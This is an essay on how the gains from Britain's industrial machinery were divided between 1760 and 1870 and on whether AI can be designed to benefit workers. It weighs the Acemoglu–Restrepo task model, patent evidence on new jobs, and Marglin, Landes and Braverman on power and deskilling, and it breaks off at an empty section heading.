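# Machine design and who gained from industrialization, and whether AI can be designed to share its gains

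## Machines, wages and the question of design

Between about 1760 and 1870, Britain became the first country to make goods on a large scale with powered machines in factories. The country as a whole grew far richer, but by many estimates its workers gained little for several decades. In some trades, most famously hand-loom cotton weaving, earnings collapsed. Economists and historians still disagree about why. Part of their disagreement is about whether inventors and factory owners could have designed and used different machines, and whether workers would have done better if they had.

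The worry that machines hurt workers is almost as old as the machines. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines left employers wanting as many workers as before. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his main book. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggest that the spread of the power loom, and the misery of the weavers who competed with it, probably changed his mind. Much of the current debate starts from the work of these two MIT economists, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize.

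Artificial intelligence has revived the argument over who gained from industrialization. In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, a Financial Times column of June 2026, O'Connor describes people in technology circles trading rival wage series from the early nineteenth century, one side to reassure and the other to warn. The warning side usually cites "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 to 1840, when British output per worker rose but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) barely did. 蒋 (2026), in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？*, asks Chinese readers how to avoid an Engels' pause in the AI wave. On the opposing side, ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that the gloomy story is "at best contested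 and, at worst, simply wrong", and that legislators who believe it will want to slow AI down.

Some of the present concern is about investment in AI, which could affect wages even if the software never took over anyone's job. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres absorb vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so money spent on them instead of on factories or offices lowers the demand for labour and slows wage growth.

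In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who train for years and earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. The first uses a camera on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for training. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork, which lets the mechanic take on harder faults. It also helps novices catch up, which veterans may not welcome. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet. All three would help keep machines flying, but they would leave mechanics with very different pay. A real industry may never face such clear options, but the example illustrates what a design choice is. It is a decision about what a machine or system does and what it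 leaves to people, made when a workable alternative existed.

### Britain from 1760 to 1870

The Industrial Revolution was not an event, as the economic historian Mokyr (2021) remarks. By its traditional dating it lasted two generations.

Cotton was mechanized first. Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn yarn into cloth, and in the mid-eighteenth century both worked by hand, mostly at home. Spinning a hundred pounds of cotton then took more than 50,000 hours of labour. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that it took 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, in 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795, when mules had begun to run partly on power. Cheap yarn created work for weavers, who earned well from about 1780 to 1800. Britain later mechanized weaving as well, with some 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. But hand weavers' pay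 had been falling since about 1800, before most of those looms existed.

Steam became important later than its fame suggests. Engines pumped water out of coal mines well before they drove much other machinery, and the industries that used them early were a small part of the economy. Steam's gains therefore came only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose finding Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?*. The railway age began around the same time, with the locomotive trials at Rainhill in 1829 and the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. Railways and heavy industry required work that few people had done before, but Acemoglu and Johnson think such work became widespread only after about 1850.

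Politics also changed in these decades. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and Manchester had no seat in Parliament. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes the reforms that followed: representation for the industrial cities from 1832, a Factory Act in 1833 that sent inspectors to enforce limits on child labour, and the repeal in the 1840s of the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. Wider voting rights and stronger trade unions came later in the century.

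Wages did eventually rise. Machajewski (2026), in *The Digital Engels' Pause*, cites Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while the real wage rose 12 per cent, and that wages then grew faster than output. The economic historian Gregory Clark's more optimistic estimates put real wages in the 1860s about 50 per cent higher than a century before. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, sets these estimates beside a series for London in which workers' standard of living had barely risen above its 1730 level.

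Wages rose within the same few decades that brought railways, new kinds of work, cheaper food, wider voting rights and factory laws, so timing alone cannot show which of these caused the increase.

### The terms, in one workshop

Acemoglu and colleagues explain several of the ideas with examples from electrical work, and an electrical contractor's workshop will serve for the rest.

Automation means that a machine takes over a task workers used to do. For example, a robot that lays cable through a building without help makes electricians' skill at laying cable less valuable, even if they find other work.

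Augmentation is technology that makes workers more productive at tasks they keep, or lets them do more than before. An electrician who switches from a hand-operated cable stripper to an electric one does the same job faster. This does not necessarily raise pay, because if every electrician speeds up, the price of the work may fall by more than the output rises.

New tasks are work that did not exist before a technology and that needs human skill. Fibre-optic cable, for example, created installation and repair jobs that nobody had done before and that took training to learn. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehouses and delivery. Because the firm could hire almost anyone for these jobs, Acemoglu and colleagues treat them as closer to more of the same work than to new tasks. They sort technologies into five groups and regard only the group that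 creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers.

The labour share is the part of national or industry income that goes to workers. Say the workshop earns £1,000 a day after paying for materials and pays £600 of it in wages, a labour share of 60 per cent. If a robot raises earnings to £1,500 and the wage bill stays at £600, the share drops to 40 per cent although nobody has taken a pay cut. The labour share can therefore fall without wages falling, but writers on this subject often confuse the two. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the US labour share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government's series began in 1947. The economist Gregory Daco told her that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate AI.

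Institutions are the laws, unions, voting rights, taxes and customs that govern bargaining and the division of income. In the same workshop with the same robot, electricians who can negotiate together may win part of the extra £500. If the law forbids this, as it did for British workers in the early nineteenth century, each electrician has to negotiate alone.

The last distinction is between average output per worker and the marginal product of labour. Average output is total output divided by the number of workers. The marginal product is the extra output from one more worker, and it guides pay because an employer loses money on anyone who adds less than their wage. Suppose ten electricians lay 1,000 metres of cable a day and an eleventh would add 80. The average is 100 metres and the marginal product is 80. If the contractor then brings in robots, and the ten electricians and the robots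 together lay 3,000 metres a day, the average triples. But because the robots set the pace, an eleventh electrician might add only 30 metres, so the contractor has less reason than before to offer a good wage.

Many economists have expected the two measures to rise together, and in a common textbook case they must. The Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output, is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

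where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technique and a is a number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour then works out as (1 − a) · Y/L. This is a fixed fraction of the average, so whatever raises one raises the other in proportion. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that nothing guarantees this in general, and that automation drives the two apart. A simple way to represent automation in the formula is as a rise in a, since machines now do a larger part of the work. If output per worker goes from 100 to 130 while a goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the marginal product falls from 70 to 65. The economy is richer and the employer's best offer is lower.

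### Where people choose

Someone invents a machine, an employer installs it, and then someone divides the proceeds. Each step involves choices, often made by different people.

Inventors choose which task to mechanize and how. Two spinning machines of the late eighteenth century show how much those choices can differ. The jenny was small enough for a home or modest workshop, and it multiplied how much one person could spin. The water-frame was suited to factories and replaced the spinner's skill. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that the poor had the jennies and the rich had the patent machines.

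Employers next decide which of the available machines to buy, where to put them, who will run them and for how many hours. Owners who gathered spinning machines into factories could control who used them and on what terms. The machinery did not determine those terms, since factories later in the century operated with shorter hours and without very young children.

How the gains are divided is a separate question. Extra income can go to wages or profits, to customers through lower prices, or to the state. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes an AI assistant that raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 per cent overall and by around 30 per cent for the less experienced. That is impressive augmentation, but these figures don't measure who receives the extra income. Leigh expects owners of capital to gain most from AI,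 even where it narrows the gaps between workers.

In practice these choices are hard to separate. Inventors build what they expect employers to buy, and employers consider wages and the law when they buy. A machine that makes workers easier to monitor also weakens their position when they ask for a raise. The distinction still matters, because a remedy aimed at the wrong choice will do little. If weavers were poor because Parliament had forbidden them to bargain, a loom designed for their benefit would not have helped them much.

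### What must be true for design to have decided

Acemoglu and Johnson write that the early machinery that cut the demand for labour, and the harsh factories that came with it, "were choices." This is a strong claim about the machines, and it is true only if three conditions hold.

1. A workable alternative existed. Someone at the time could have built a different machine for the same job, with the materials and knowledge then available. A design that only a later engineer could have made work does not count.
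2. The alternative would have divided the gains differently. Two looms can differ in a hundred details and leave the same people with the same pay, in which case the choice between them mattered to engineers and to nobody else.
3. Cost alone did not rule it out. If any employer who picked the alternative would have lost the trade to cheaper rivals, then prices made the decision.

Cost is the hardest of these to judge. A machine's running cost depends partly on the law. For example, a loom that a child can mind is cheap only where employers may hire children. Running cost also depends on how much work engineers have put into the design. A design they have refined for twenty years will usually cost less to run than one they dropped at the start, so a late comparison may only reflect which design they chose to develop. Acemoglu and colleagues count this path dependence among the reasons firms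 invest too little in "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable.

The case for steering AI depends on a fourth condition, that someone can change the choice in time. Even if a historian shows that a better machine was possible, affordable and fairer, it may be that no inventor, employer or minister of the day could have brought it about. Kishtainy is fairly hopeful that someone can now, since governments have policy tools that they lacked in the early nineteenth century, though he adds that for the moment corporations make most of the choices about AI. The change could also come too late to help the people whom the machines displace. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate by Mokyr and his co-authors that British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity.

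There are three competing views of who gained from industrial machinery, during Britain's industrialization and since. The first is that the gains depend on the direction of technical change, meaning which tasks and inputs new inventions save or make more valuable. The second is that they depend on power and institutions, so the same machine can enrich workers under one set of laws and impoverish them under another. The third is that they depend on scarcity, prices and time, with wages following the supply of labour, the cost of food and the slow spread of new methods far more than anyone's design.

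## The view that the direction of technology decides

Economists who hold the first view reject what Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that whatever raises output per worker will eventually raise wages too. The reasoning is that better methods make workers more valuable, so employers compete to hire them and pay rises without anyone having planned it. If that were right, it would hardly matter to workers which machines inventors produced, as long as the machines raised productivity.

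Acemoglu and Johnson set out their alternative in *Power and Progress* (2023) and applied it to cotton weaving in their 2024 article. They accept that living standards have risen enormously since the Industrial Revolution. But they argue that employers pay workers according to the marginal product of labour, which a machine can lower even while it raises the average product. Whether workers gain therefore depends on the kind of machine.

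### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo at first believed in what is now called the productivity bandwagon, the idea that workers share in the gains from new machines. The first edition of his *Principles*, in 1817, contained nothing about machines harming workers. That year John Barton, who had just published a tract on the condition of the labouring classes, wrote to him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo wrote back to disagree. The cotton trade gave him a good precedent. When machines put hand spinners out of work in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created so many weaving jobs that the trade soon absorbed them. Many economists of the day expected displaced workers to find new work just as painlessly everywhere.

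In 1819 Ricardo entered Parliament and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, which governed relief for the destitute. Hand-loom weavers were protesting about their pay, and that August the authorities broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester by force, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. By 1821 Ricardo had added the chapter "On Machinery" to his book. In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do all the work of labour, there would be no demand for labour.

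Scholars disagree about why Ricardo changed his mind. Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter, among others, noticed that the new chapter closely resembles Barton's reasoning. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that Ricardo had already considered and rejected Barton's argument, so events in the cotton districts are the likelier cause, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary from an MIT research centre, presents this cause as certain and says that he witnessed the weavers' collapse first-hand. Acemoglu and Johnson's inference does not seem very strong, because people do reject an argument and accept it four years later, and what Ricardo heard in Parliament may have made Barton's argument persuasive.

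It is also unclear how far Ricardo changed his mind. Mokyr and his co-authors read him as still expecting higher productivity to bring more saving and, eventually, more demand for labour. On that reading, he rejected the productivity bandwagon only for the short run.

### Tasks, machines and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model when the bandwagon should fail. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning and weaving the fibre, dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result. In older models, technology makes labour or capital more productive at every task. But a welding robot takes over the welding instead of making the welder better at it.

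Imagine the tasks in a line of length 1, with those that suit machines best at one end and those that suit people best at the other. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do everything from I to the far end, N. In the simplest version of the model the wage is

w = (N − I) · Y/L

Here Y/L is output per worker, as before, and N − I is the share of tasks that people do. N − I replaces 1 − a in the Cobb-Douglas formula for the marginal product, and in this version it is also the labour share of income. If N is 1 and I is 0.3, people do 0.7 of the tasks. If output is £100 a day per worker, the wage is then £70.

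If engineers automate another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.4 and labour's share falls to 0.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect, and by itself it would cut the wage to £60. The productivity effect pushes the wage up. Employers switched to machines because machines were cheaper, so output grows, and demand grows for people in the tasks they still do. For the wage to rise overall, output per worker has to grow by more than 0.7/0.6 − 1, or 16.7 per cent. If it grows by 10 per cent, the wage falls from £70 to £66 even though the economy is richer.

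The size of the productivity effect depends on how much employers save. If the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed, the model multiplies output per worker by

(cost of the task by hand ÷ cost by machine)^0.1

where 0.1 is the share of tasks automated and the costs are averages over the changeover. A machine that does the work for 70 per cent of what labour costs adds only 3.6 per cent to output, and the wage drops to about £62. One that does it for a tenth of the cost adds 26 per cent, and the wage rises to more than £75. To break even, the machine would have to do the work for little more than a fifth of the labour cost.

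Mediocre machines are therefore worse for workers than brilliant ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced many people and which most customers think is poor.

The same machine can also help workers in one country and hurt them in another. Where labour is scarce and expensive, replacing it saves a lot, so the productivity effect is large. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing fast, than in the United States. This partly supports the view that scarcity decides, since the effect of a design then depends on what labour cost when employers adopted it.

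New tasks extend the line at the human end, raising N in the model, and an equal length of old tasks is removed at the machine end. If N goes from 1 to 1.05 while I stays at 0.4, people do 0.65 of the tasks and the growth needed to protect the wage falls to 7.7 per cent. If N reaches 1.1, labour's share is back at 0.7 and any growth raises the wage. Even with the mediocre machine, workers would then get about £72.50, before counting whatever the new tasks add to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this return of labour the reinstatement effect.

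Acemoglu and Restrepo find both effects in nineteenth-century America. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced farmhands, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. Agriculture made up a third of the economy, yet national demand for labour rose. Activity moved from farms to industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and industry's labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. They attribute the increase in industry's labour share to new tasks, such as jobs in farm-equipment factories and, later, in offices.

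### Where the assumptions matter

Some simplifications in this arithmetic are harmless. For example, it sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one task for another, at 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer 0.8 for American industries. With that figure, and a 10 per cent rise in the cost of hiring machines, the break-even point moves only from 16.7 to about 17.6 per cent.

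Fixing the number of machines is a much bigger assumption. Suppose instead that investors supply as many machines as employers want at an unchanged price, and that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. Competition keeps the price of goods equal to their cost. The new method has lowered that cost and machines are no more expensive to hire, so the wage must rise until cost and price are equal again. The mediocre machine that lowered the wage by 11 per cent would now raise it by about 10 per cent, because employers would keep adding machines until output per worker had grown by about 29 per cent.

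Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge this case in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because it means that a bad design can explain a long stagnation in wages only if capital arrived slowly. How fast capital arrives depends on saving and time. This is roughly the long run that Mokyr finds in Ricardo.

The model also assumes competitive markets, where nobody has the power to push pay away from the marginal product. This assumption matters most in Acemoglu and Restrepo's empirical work. They calculate how much of the change in an industry's labour share can be explained by the prices of labour and capital, and attribute the rest to automation or new tasks. If a union lost its bargaining power and pay fell, they would count the fall as automation. This objection applies both to their estimate that displacement has outpaced new tasks in America since 1987 and to their reading of the rise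 in industry's labour share after 1850.

AI most threatens the assumption that people will be better than machines at the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that some new tasks suit machines from the start. If machines could take over every new task as soon as it appeared, I would rise along with N and labour's share would never recover. This is the situation Ricardo described in his letter.

### New work since 1940

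The theory holds only if there are two kinds of invention that affect workers differently. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tested whether there are, using American data from 1940 to 2018.

To identify new tasks, the researchers used an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for the staff who classify people's answers. Managers add a new title when it turns up often enough. The index has some 35,000 occupational titles, and the researchers compared editions to see roughly when each appeared. "Airplane designer" entered by 1950, "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

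They estimate that roughly 60 per cent of Americans at work in 2018 held jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers. These are approximations, because the Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them.

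For inventions, they used software to measure how similar in meaning each US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018 was to descriptions of each occupation. A patent counted as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles, which indicate what the occupation produces. By this test, a 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment was automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails was augmentation for nail technicians.

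An occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2 per cent faster over a decade, while automation patents made no clear difference to new titles once the researchers allowed for augmentation. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The researchers could tell these effects apart even though the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent.

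Rising demand for a service could produce both patents and jobs, which would make the patents look more important than they were. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict inventions, assuming that nobody foresaw when the breakthroughs would come. They still found that augmentation led to new job titles and automation did not, though the estimates for 1940 to 1980 are less secure.

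Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also find that augmentation patents now lead to new job titles at about half the earlier rate. Automation also seems to be eliminating more jobs than before, but the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

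This is good evidence that the kind of invention matters to the people in an occupation. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have chosen a kind that was better for workers, since a single patent can augment one occupation and automate another. One patent for securing data augmented the work of computer scientists and automated the work of office-machine operators. Many new job titles also had little to do with inventions. Tattooers and hypnotherapists appeared as tastes and incomes changed, and competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it affected.

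### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) applies the distinction between automation and augmentation to AI. The title refers to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if its answers pass for a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies have pursued imitation ever since, and that it is the wrong goal. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and clay pots, but nothing close to modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods.

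The trap concerns power. A worker whose knowledge is essential to a firm can ask for good pay and a say in decisions, and the firm cannot take that knowledge away. If the same knowledge is in software, the firm can own and copy it. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but if those in control stopped sharing it, the people who had received it would have nothing to withhold and no way to improve their position.

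Brynjolfsson gives reasons why this could happen without anyone intending it. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing task than to reorganize the business, and wages are usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on income from labour and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two firms each made a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the second would generate far less tax.

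Brynjolfsson's account of incentives is more convincing than his history. He credits augmentation with the more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820, but cheaper food and more capital per worker would also have raised what an hour's pay could buy. He cites an early version of the new-work study as showing that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the study counted job titles, and many of them, such as solar electrician, are specialities within old occupations. He also reports that he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but that work dates from 2018, and AI can do far more now.

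### Better machines and stronger workers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in growth when technology raises the marginal product of labour and workers have the power to claim part of the gain. Good design is therefore not enough, because an employer may keep most of what a better machine brings in if workers have no vote, no union and no other job to go to. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, argues that even if AI creates new tasks, workers will need political and bargaining power to secure their share.

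Acemoglu and Johnson think the direction of technical change depends on the bargaining power of the people it affects, as well as on prices. They attribute the improvement after about 1850 to stronger unions and wider voting rights as well as to new technology, including American methods that used standardized parts to make unskilled workers more productive. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of design hard to isolate, since a change in machinery may itself result from a change in power.

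The task model and the patent study make it likely that different inventions divide the gains differently, but neither can establish that a workable and affordable alternative existed at the time. Acemoglu and Johnson can point to the jenny and the water-frame in spinning, but they describe no alternative to the power loom in weaving, where the harm was worst. Their claim that the organization of the factories was a choice is better supported.

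The hand-loom weavers' good years before 1800 are hard to reconcile with the claim that workers need both kinds of help, since cheap yarn raised their pay when few men could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that these weavers had some power, because they worked at home, set their own hours and sold cloth rather than labour. They could add that prosperity without political rights lasted only twenty years.

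## The view that power and institutions decide

Writers who put power first often conflate two claims. The first is that institutions determine how the gains are divided, whatever the machine, so mill workers with votes and unions could have earned more from the same mills. The second is that powerful people choose the machines that suit them, so design both results from power and affects who gains.

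The two views are compatible but call for different remedies. If institutions divide the gains, reformers can leave the machines alone and work for the vote, the right to bargain or a tax on profits. People who blame slow wage growth in America on the decline of its unions often reason this way. But if owners choose machines for the control they bring, such reforms may come too late, because workers have little bargaining power when anyone could replace them after a week's training. Workers would then need a say before the employer buys the machine, or before anyone pays for the research. Inventing a fairer machine would not be enough, since employers would have no reason to buy it.

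### The law in the early factories

The historian E. P. Thompson made the best-known case that power decided who gained in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), and he cared about much more than wages. Acemoglu and Johnson quote his description of families weaving at home, where small children wound bobbins, teenagers worked a second loom, and the family could talk and sing as they worked and eat when they chose. Weavers who went into a mill gave this up and became "hands". In 1820 cotton factories paid about 124 pence a week and hand weaving paid about 99, yet some 240,000 people still wove by hand. Thompson thought weavers resisted the factories until poverty forced them in. Factory jobs may also have been too scarce, since the factories employed only about 11,000 weavers that year.

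The law gave these workers few ways to resist. Hardly any could vote. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, for workers to act together for higher pay or shorter hours. The 1800 Act also banned employers from combining to cut wages, but the government did not enforce that part. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill in the area.

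Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. Strikes followed, and a new Act in 1825 let workers combine over pay and hours but punished "molestation" and "obstruction", terms that courts could interpret broadly. The right to bargain does little for workers whom an employer can easily replace, and repeal did not visibly help the hand-loom weavers. Their weekly pay had fallen from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and by 1830 it was 75. Anyone could learn the trade quickly and practise it in a cottage, so weavers who refused a low price could not stop others from accepting it.

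The Factory Acts are better evidence that institutions matter. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. An Act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. Owners could comply with the machinery they already had, which supports the claim about institutions on hours and child labour, though the claim is harder to support on wages.

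### Whether wages waited for the vote

If political and legal power raised wages, wages should have risen after workers gained that power. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to most male householders in the towns, and the Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions a secure legal status and protected their funds. Neither law can have started the rise in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson report widespread agreement that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, about thirty years before the first of these laws, and Clark's figures show some increase as early as the 1810s.

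Some earlier reforms are doubtful causes of rising wages, even though their dates fit. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. The Factory Act of 1833 brought inspectors into textile mills, yet the real pay of cotton factory workers hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. If legal protection had been driving wages up, these workers should have been among the first to benefit.

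Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the 1871 Act partly recognized unions that already existed, such as the national one that skilled engineers formed in 1851. A law can also affect how fast wages rise, or what share of income workers get, without having started the rise. Still, even the rough date that Acemoglu and Johnson give for widely shared gains, 1850, is well before 1867. Causation may also have run partly the other way, since better-paid workers could more easily afford union dues and a house that qualified them to vote.

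Power may also depend on how many people want the work. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988) compares trades that used the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home. In the East Midlands, where labour was plentiful, hosiery merchants could exploit the knitters badly. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, local farming arrangements limited the number of people looking for this work, and woollen clothiers stayed independent well into the nineteenth century. Town corporations did something similar for the ribbon weavers of Coventry. In all these places, institutions mattered largely through whether they made labour scarce.

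### Machines as weapons against strikes

Both admirers and enemies of the factory have argued that owners choose machines for the power they give over workers. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the mills and approved of them, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that owners who put science to use would always make unruly workers docile. He had in mind the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that employers hoped would free them from their most militant spinners. Karl Marx drew on Ure in *Capital* and agreed with him about the purpose of machinery, but did not celebrate it. Marx, as quoted by Berg, called machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes. In his account, employers first divided a craft into simple, repetitive operations. A machine could then take these over, and the craftsman's skill lost its value.

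A machine that breaks strikes may also save money, so it is hard to tell which reason led an employer to buy it. The difference matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose a union has won a craftsman £40 a month when he could earn only £30 elsewhere. Economists call the extra £10 a rent. A machine with an unskilled minder can do the same work for £35. If the employer buys it, he saves £5 and the craftsman loses £10. The economy is £5 worse off, because work that used to take £30 worth of labour now takes £35 worth of labour and machinery.

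Without the rent, the employer would have kept the craftsman. So a machine can cost the employer less because of how people divided the income beforehand, even if it uses more resources than the method it replaces. The two remedies can also conflict, because a stronger union wins larger rents, which give employers more reason to automate its members' jobs. Even a machine an employer never installs can lower pay, since the threat of buying it limits what the union can demand.

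### Marglin, Landes and the origin of the factory

In *What Do Bosses Do?*, the economist Marglin (1974) extended the argument from machines to the factory itself, asking why workers had lost control of how they made things. He argued that employers gathered workers under one roof because at home people decided for themselves when and how hard to work, and some kept back part of the materials. He rejected the usual explanation that factories were technically superior, meaning that they got more output from the same inputs. As evidence, he pointed to jenny spinning, hand-loom weaving and file-making, where people used much the same techniques in cottages and in factories. Berg quotes his central claim that "discipline and supervision could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior."

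The historian David Landes replied to Marglin twelve years later in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986). He opens by challenging Marglin to explain why, if employers make so much money and contribute so little, workers don't hire the machines and the expertise and keep the money themselves. A shortage of credit is one possible answer. Berg notes that many people who worked at home were in debt to a single merchant, which made it hard for them to sell to anyone else.

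Landes accepted that employers wanted more control over their workers, but he argued that cottage work was so cheap that discipline alone could not have made factories profitable. Factories spread once there were powered machines to put in them, and it was "not the wish, but the muscle" that made them succeed. He thought the new spinning machines were so much more efficient than hand labour that mills could have paid more for workers and still made a profit. He also doubted that compulsion was cheap. McConnel & Kennedy, then the largest firm in the kingdom, took over a country mill that relied on parish apprentices, young people bound to work there. The apprentices sang revolutionary songs on the way to work, and the firm offered them their freedom because they were more trouble than they were worth.

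Marglin and Landes disagree partly because they measure efficiency differently. If a supervisor makes spinners work harder for the same pay, each pound of yarn costs the employer less, but Marglin does not regard that as efficiency because the spinners have put in more effort. The economist Oliver Williamson offered a less political explanation for the rise of factories, arguing that they saved on transport and stocks and made it easier to check quality. If so, an employer could have gained from a factory even without new machines or harder work.

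Landes seems right about why the large cotton mills were so hard to compete with, but he assumes that the machines had to be large, and the water-frame is a good reason to doubt that. Richard Arkwright's water-frame of 1769 was small and turned by a handle. A replica in the Science Museum in London spins well, which suggests that cottagers could have used the frame as they used the jenny. The historian Richard Hills, whom Berg cites, argued that Arkwright's partnership feared that cottagers would copy the machine at home, where nobody could enforce the patent. The partnership therefore licensed the frame only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of the machine as small.

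This is the best evidence in the debate that someone with power chose a design with large consequences for workers. But the motive was to protect a patent, and Hills inferred it from the terms of the licence. A replica can show that a small frame would have worked, but not that a cottager turning a handle could have matched the price of yarn from a water-powered mill.

Small workshops did not always share their gains well either. Birmingham and Sheffield kept inventive metal trades in small units long after cotton had moved into mills, and later writers have treated them as an alternative path that industry could have followed. But Berg finds that large firms dominated Birmingham's small ones from at least the first half of the nineteenth century. Sheffield's independent "little masters" multiplied when trade was bad, and merchants largely dictated their terms. Marglin said little about machinery.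 As Berg points out, he treated it as neutral and looked for power in the organization of work, whereas Marx had found it in the machine.

### Braverman and deskilling

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, took up Marx's argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that twentieth-century managers had studied skilled work, taken the planning out of it and left workers with the simple operations. This is deskilling, or redesigning work so that it needs less training and workers are easier to replace.

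Part of his case came from Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, who explained in 1832 how an employer gains by dividing up a job. If one person does everything, the employer must pay all day for the skill that the hardest step requires. If several people share the job, the employer pays only for the skill each step needs. In a 1757 account of Birmingham button-making, quoted by Berg, a man stamping buttons earned 14 to 18 pence a day. A child who placed and removed each button earned a penny or two, and together they stamped at least twice as many as he did alone. Labour cost per button therefore fell by nearly half, with the same press. Landes, who opposed this school, wrote that Braverman's revival of Babbage's point "was badly needed".

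It is less clear that low-paid work was unskilled. Berg argues that employers valued children's quick fingers but did not pay for them. An overseer at a Birmingham press shop said that girls who started at nine were less nimble than those who started at seven. If Berg is right, the low pay reflected the weak position of children and women as much as the content of the job, and a count of "unskilled" jobs will exaggerate how much skill had disappeared. Braverman's general account also fits badly with the many new professional jobs that Autor and colleagues found in America after 1940, though particular trades could still have lost their skill.

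Some of Braverman's critics were Marxists themselves. Residua's *Toward a Critique of Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1976) criticizes him for never analysing how people might use the same technology under socialism, and argues that work there would be essentially different. On this view, institutions determine what work is like, and the design of the machine matters much less.

### Winner's cases and his critics

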